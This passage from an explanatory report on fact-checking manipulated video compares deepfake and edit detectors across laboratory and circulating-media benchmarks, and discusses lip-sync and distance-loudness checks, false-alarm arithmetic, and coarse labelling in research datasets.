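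Yang and colleagues attribute the poor localisation partly to too little information to tell misleading cuts from normal ones. The design made this worse because the step that looked for deceptive cuts received the picture without the speech, and 16 evenly spaced frames from a five-minute video are about 19 seconds apart. Errors in one step also carried over to the next. Larger models with the soundtrack would probably do better, but without the original they would still have to guess what the editor had removed.

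### When does a cut change the meaning?

A more useful test would compare what a viewer learns from the clip with what the full recording supports. Software could transcribe both, align the transcripts and restore the missing sentences, and a language model would then judge whether the clip's message still follows. Cutting "Good morning" would leave the message unchanged, but cutting "If parliament ends the subsidy" would turn a conditional promise into an unconditional one, and the software could show a fact-checker the missing words. GroundLie360 would suit this test because its 588 supporting videos include originals.

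Comparing transcripts can show that footage was cut, but deciding whether the cut misleads takes judgement, as the Panorama case shows. The transcripts show that Trump never spoke those words in that order, and nobody disputes the edit. Shah accepted in his letter that it "did give the impression of a direct call for violent action" and apologised. In court, the BBC called it "ordinary editing" that shortened a 70-minute speech to 12 seconds, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). The judge, Jeffrey Kuntz, wrote on 10 November 2026 that it was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different". He let the defamation claim proceed without deciding its merits, as Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) also reports. Three weeks later the BBC argued that the clip's implications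 "are true or substantially true" (Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle*, 2026).

So the parties agree about the splice but disagree about whether its message was false. That depends on the rest of the speech and on what happened that day, and a language model's judgment would be another opinion.

The slowed Pelosi video has the same words as the original, so comparing transcripts doesn't help, but the alignment drifts steadily, which reveals the change of speed. Another Pelosi video from that week, which Trump shared on Twitter, is harder to judge. Fox Business had put a series of her verbal stumbles back to back. The voice was at normal speed, every stumble was real, and the cuts were obvious. Farid told Nichols that the video was unfair, because anyone who speaks in public as much as she does would look the same. Aligning it with the full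 news conference would show how much fluent speech the editors had left out. A fact-checker could then count her stumbles per minute over the whole event and compare that rate with her other appearances.

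## Do laboratory results hold for footage in circulation?

Detectors that score above 90% on laboratory collections usually do much worse on media from social platforms, and some do no better than guessing. Most laboratory clips show one person facing the camera, with little background noise. By the time a fact-checker receives a clip, other people have often cropped it, added subtitles or music and uploaded it again. The causes of the drop are hard to establish because tests on circulating media seldom record what kind of manipulation each clip contains.

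### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects media that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public, and some through Community Notes on X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of sound and 1,975 pictures, in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the items, mostly by finding the original or a fact-check, and discarded those they couldn't settle. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the videos and changed 6.6% of their labels.

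The researchers then ran published detectors on the collection without retraining them. The figures are AUCs.

| Detector | Examines | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Picture | 96% | 63% |
| Styleflow | Picture | 95% | 51% |
| RawNet2 | Sound | 99% | 53% |
| AASIST | Sound | 100% | 43% |
| NPR | Still pictures | 98% | 53% |
| Feng and colleagues | Voice against picture | 94.5% (FakeAVCeleb), 87% (KoDF) | 58% |
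| FGI | Voice against picture | 84.5% (FakeAVCeleb), 98% (DFDC) | 42% |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' performance fell by about half on average, which leaves a detector that started near 100% doing no better than chance. Comparing voice with picture did not prevent the drop. The detector from Feng and colleagues, which was trained only on real footage, declined about as much as the others.

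That last result is hard to interpret, though, because the collection is about AI manipulation and a clip counts as real if AI didn't alter it, however misleading it is. Real photographs out of context, human impersonators and heavily edited videos made of genuine clips all count as real. So does a genuine video that someone dubbed, if the team found the original. If the lips and sound were completely out of step and the team found no original, it dropped the clip.

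Under these rules, the video of the minister's press conference would count as real even with a false caption, a deceptive cut, or a new voice over the untouched picture. A lip check that correctly flagged the mismatch in the dubbed version would be scored as wrong. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many of the videos are dubbed, so it isn't clear how much of the fall to 58% comes from the labels. Some of it surely comes from detection errors, since the collection also contains fakes with redrawn lips.

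Training on 60% of the items and testing on the rest raised GenConViT's AUC to 82% and that of the best sound detector, P3, from 58% to 92%. Image detectors improved little. The best of the commercial systems, whose makers hadn't seen the test data, reached 79% on video and 93% on sound. The sound figures are probably too high because some labels depend on commercial detectors' own results. When the team couldn't find a recording's source, they called it fake only if at least two of those detectors agreed.

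These gains fit the argument for wider training data, but the training and test clips came from the same year and the same websites, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on clips made with later generators.

Some weaknesses remained after the extra training. Sound detectors were about 18 points less accurate on clips with music, and their rate of missed fakes rose by 26 points. People often add music to fakes, and it is an easy way to hide a cloned voice. Video detectors were about 17 points less accurate when only some of the faces were fake, and 35 points less accurate when the altered part was an object, a body or a place. Most are designed for clips that are fake throughout and in which the fake part is a face, so they are poorly suited to partial edits.

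### Collections from 2025 and 2026

*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but every detector struggled, and simple manipulations reduced performance most on video. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites another test, by the identity-checking company Sumsub, in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

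Realistic data for sound detectors is scarce. *AUDDT* (2025) examined 31 audio collections and found that only three were gathered from circulation. Fewer than a quarter systematically included damage such as telephone compression. Most of the genuine speech was recorded indoors for speech recognition, and detectors trained on such speech can mistake an expressive human voice for a synthetic one.

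*Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFake-MIX, the newest large collection, which includes clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. LAA-Net, a detector that uses only the picture, was 99% accurate on laboratory data but 69% accurate on the platform clips.

To look for causes, Yang and colleagues added typical social media clutter to laboratory videos. The table shows the accuracy of Xception, an image-recognition network, after training on two collections.

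| Added to the video | Trained on FaceForensics++ | Trained on DeeperForensics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.3% | 99.4% |
| Watermark | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Subtitles | 62.4% | 73.4% |
| Scrolling viewer comments | 48.7% | 81.2% |
| Emojis and stickers | 57.7% | 67.3% |

Subtitles lowered scores by 18 to 26 points, although a caption check depends on them. Retouching also increased another network's errors. Heavy brightening of faces raised the share of fakes that passed as real from 21.7% to 35.0%, and heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real pictures wrongly flagged from 27.1% to 39.3%. Skin smoothing is common on social media, so it could cause many false alarms. Adding similar overlays to the training data improved accuracy on real-world clips by only about 5%.

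Flaws in a dataset can also inflate laboratory scores. Software that makes fakes usually saves the file again, which changes its compression. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) points out that this change can reveal which clips are fake, much as the opening silence did in FakeAVCeleb.

### How image detectors age

A detector can also get worse without anyone changing it. Chrysidis and colleagues split their test of AI-generated and miscaptioned pictures from X into six-month periods. The table shows the share of AI-generated pictures each system caught.

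| System | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general-purpose) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False alarms stayed roughly level, so genuine photographs didn't become harder to recognise. The most likely explanation is that newer generators leave fewer of the marks these systems detect. RINE's overall accuracy fell from 74% to 54%, four points above guessing. Some of the older pictures may have been in the general-purpose models' training data, which would exaggerate those models' decline but can't explain the fall of the specialised detectors.

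The study covers still pictures, and video detectors may lose accuracy at a different rate. Even a video detector that stayed accurate would miss most misleading videos, since about three quarters of those in the same Community Notes data were real footage with a false caption.

### Honest footage in which voice and lips disagree

Checks that compare voice with lip movements should stay effective longer because they don't depend on traces left by a generator, though redrawing the lips weakens them. However, voice and lips often don't match even in footage that isn't meant to deceive.

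Dubbing is the clearest case. When a news programme lays an interpreter's voice over a foreign politician, a lip check will correctly find a mismatch. The mismatch is deceptive only if the post presents the new voice as the politician's own. Software could therefore report that the voice and mouth don't match, instead of labelling the video "fake", and leave a person or a caption check to decide whether the dubbing is disclosed.

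Narrators cause a similar problem. Before comparing anything, the software has to determine whether the person on screen is the one talking. If it attributes a narrator's voice to the minister shown in silent pictures, it flags an ordinary report as a suspected forgery. A forger can exploit the same ambiguity by cutting to the audience during the false words.

Most detectors correct a constant delay between sound and picture, so delay is a serious problem mainly when it drifts during the clip. Music and crowd noise hide the speech.

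Compression harms lip checks less than it harms searches for traces of manipulation, at least in the test by Shahzad and colleagues, where the voice-and-lips detector kept its score under heavy compression. But footage in circulation has other problems too. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts that the human rights organisation WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. A suspected AI video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky was too low in resolution for the detectors to give a conclusive result. An alleged WhatsApp call by the former Bolivian president Evo Morales arrived as a recording of another device playing the file. In Georgia, software flagged genuine video evidence against protesters as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and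 drawn a red circle, which experts recognised as ordinary editing.

The mouth may also be too small, turned away or out of focus. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Deepfake Detection via Distance-Speech Consistency*, picked 40 circulating clips in which the speaker moves around noticeably. SpeechForensics, which had scored 99% on FakeAVCeleb, had an AUC of 51% on these clips. AuViRe, which tries to reconstruct sound from picture and picture from sound, had an AUC of 55%.

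### Checking distance against loudness

Kim and colleagues propose checking the voice against the speaker's distance when the lips are no help. Sound spreads out as it travels, so its intensity at distance d from a source of power P is P / (4πd²). If the minister steps back from one metre to two, her voice reaches the microphone with a quarter of the intensity, a drop of about 6 decibels. A voice added later may not change in this way as she moves.

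Phones adjust their recording volume automatically, which hides changes in loudness, so the method uses ratios instead:

1. One program finds the face in each frame and another estimates how far away it is.
2. A third program separates the speech from the other sound.
3. For each 0.3 seconds, the software computes two ratios. One compares the speech with the background noise. The other compares the sound that arrives within 50 milliseconds with the echoes that follow. Both should fall as the speaker moves away.
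4. The software groups these values by distance. Within each group it measures their spread (variance) and how varied they are (entropy).
5. A small network, trained on real and fake clips, turns five such numbers into a verdict.

Kim and colleagues trained this detector on 300 videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024 and gave the two lip-based detectors further training on the same videos. The second test collection, from the AuViRe team, mostly shows speakers who keep still. The figures are AUCs.

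| Detector | Deepfake-Eval-2024 (180 clips) | Mostly still speakers (330 clips) | Moving speakers (40 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechForensics | 69.6% | 78.2% | 51.0% |
| AuViRe | 68.9% | 64.3% | 55.2% |
| Distance and loudness | 73.3% | 65.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance and loudness with SpeechForensics | 77.9% | 79.7% | – |

Averaging the scores of the distance check and SpeechForensics worked better than using either one alone on both larger collections, which suggests that they catch different fakes. The lead on moving speakers is less certain, because with only 40 clips, chance alone can shift an AUC by 15 points in either direction, and the researchers chose the clips by hand to suit this kind of check.

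It's also unclear how much of the result comes from distance. The detector doesn't directly test whether the ratios fall as the speaker moves away. Its design assumes that fakes have lower entropy because synthetic speech tends to be more uniform, a trace of synthesis unrelated to where the speaker stands. Kim and colleagues removed each kind of measurement in turn but don't report results without the distance groups, which would have settled the question.

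The method suits phone videos and street interviews better than political footage. If a minister wears a microphone on her jacket or speaks into one on the lectern, her distance from the camera has no effect on the sound. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that close microphones weaken the check, as do rapid changes in background noise.

### Crisis footage without faces

The distance check still needs a visible face, and much of the footage that matters most has none. Wojciak and anlen mention videos of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran and of the bombing of Evin prison. Many detectors analyse faces, so they do not work on explosions, fires or night operations. The Borhan Street clip was also a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage. Re-recording it this way had removed the file's metadata and blurred any traces of manipulation.

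Benchmarks have the same gap. Chandra and colleagues removed videos without realistic faces from Deepfake-Eval-2024, so even the poor scores on it don't cover such footage. AV-FABLE includes sounds and actions without a speaker, but its videos show everyday activities such as cooking.

The delay between light and sound might also help reveal manipulation. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so the flash of a distant explosion should come well before the boom. If they coincide, someone has probably added or moved the sound. Kim and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to sources other than speakers, but they tested only speech. Checking the delay would not work on genuine security footage without sound, which is common, and a careful forger could insert the right delay. For now, tracing earlier copies and matching buildings to a known place are more reliable.

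### 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones

Even a detector that kept its laboratory accuracy on a platform would raise mostly false alarms if few uploads were manipulated. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 uploaded clips are manipulated, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 manipulated clips and 4,995 genuine ones, so fewer than one warning in fifty would be right. If a fact-checker needed ten minutes for each warning, checking them all would take about 850 hours.

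The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching all 100 manipulated clips would add only five correct warnings. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Current detectors fall far short of that on circulating media. After its extra training, GenConViT caught 65% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and wrongly flagged 17% of the real videos. At those rates, it would flag 65 manipulated clips in the batch and about 17,000 genuine ones.

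The same detector, which catches 95% of manipulated clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, is much more useful when people have already picked out suspicious clips. If 200 of 1,000 clips that readers send to a newsroom are manipulated, it would flag 190 of them and 40 genuine clips, so about five in six warnings would be right.

Requiring two detectors to agree also helps. If their errors were independent, two detectors with these rates would jointly flag 90 manipulated clips and about 250 genuine ones in the large batch. But errors are seldom independent, because a blurred re-upload with music can make both detectors fail. A lip check and a search for earlier copies should make a better pair than two trace detectors, because they have less in common.

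### What a real-or-fake verdict hides

All these tests give each detector one score for everything it should catch. This is common. Of the 51 papers on video misinformation that Braun and colleagues reviewed, 42 present algorithms that label a video only as real or fake. One, *Watch Those Words*, checks whether sound and picture are in sync. That count understates interest in these checks, because the review leaves out most research on deepfake detection, where they are common. But it does suggest that few systems designed for misleading posts use them.

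None of the 27 datasets in the review labels dubbing as a separate kind of deception. The *Watch Those Words* data contain swapped soundtracks, but these are labelled only as "fake". Impersonation and staged scenes have no labels of their own either.

A made-up test with 100 misleading videos shows why this matters.

| Detector | Miscaptioned (70) | AI-generated (20) | Dubbed (10) | Caught in total |
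|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 62 | 18 | 10 | 90 |

If clips are labelled only "misleading", the two detectors look identical. Detector A's developers could describe it as a check of voice against lips and publish a detection rate of 90% without learning that it misses every dubbed clip.

A detector that uses account details or comments could score well without analysing the video. One study in the review found that 81% of publishers of real news videos had verified accounts, compared with 11% of publishers of fake ones. Another found doubtful comments such as "Fake!" under 18% of fake videos and 4% of real ones. A detector that relied on these clues alone would fail on a false clip that came from a verified account and had no comments yet.

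The mismatch between claims and tests is widespread. In 21 of the 51 papers, Braun and colleagues could trace the argument from a kind of deception to the method meant to detect it. Fifteen of those 21 used only datasets that don't record which kind of deception each video contains. The papers that did use such labels each tested only on their own data, so their results can't be compared with anyone else's. None of the 51 papers lists coarse labels as a limitation.
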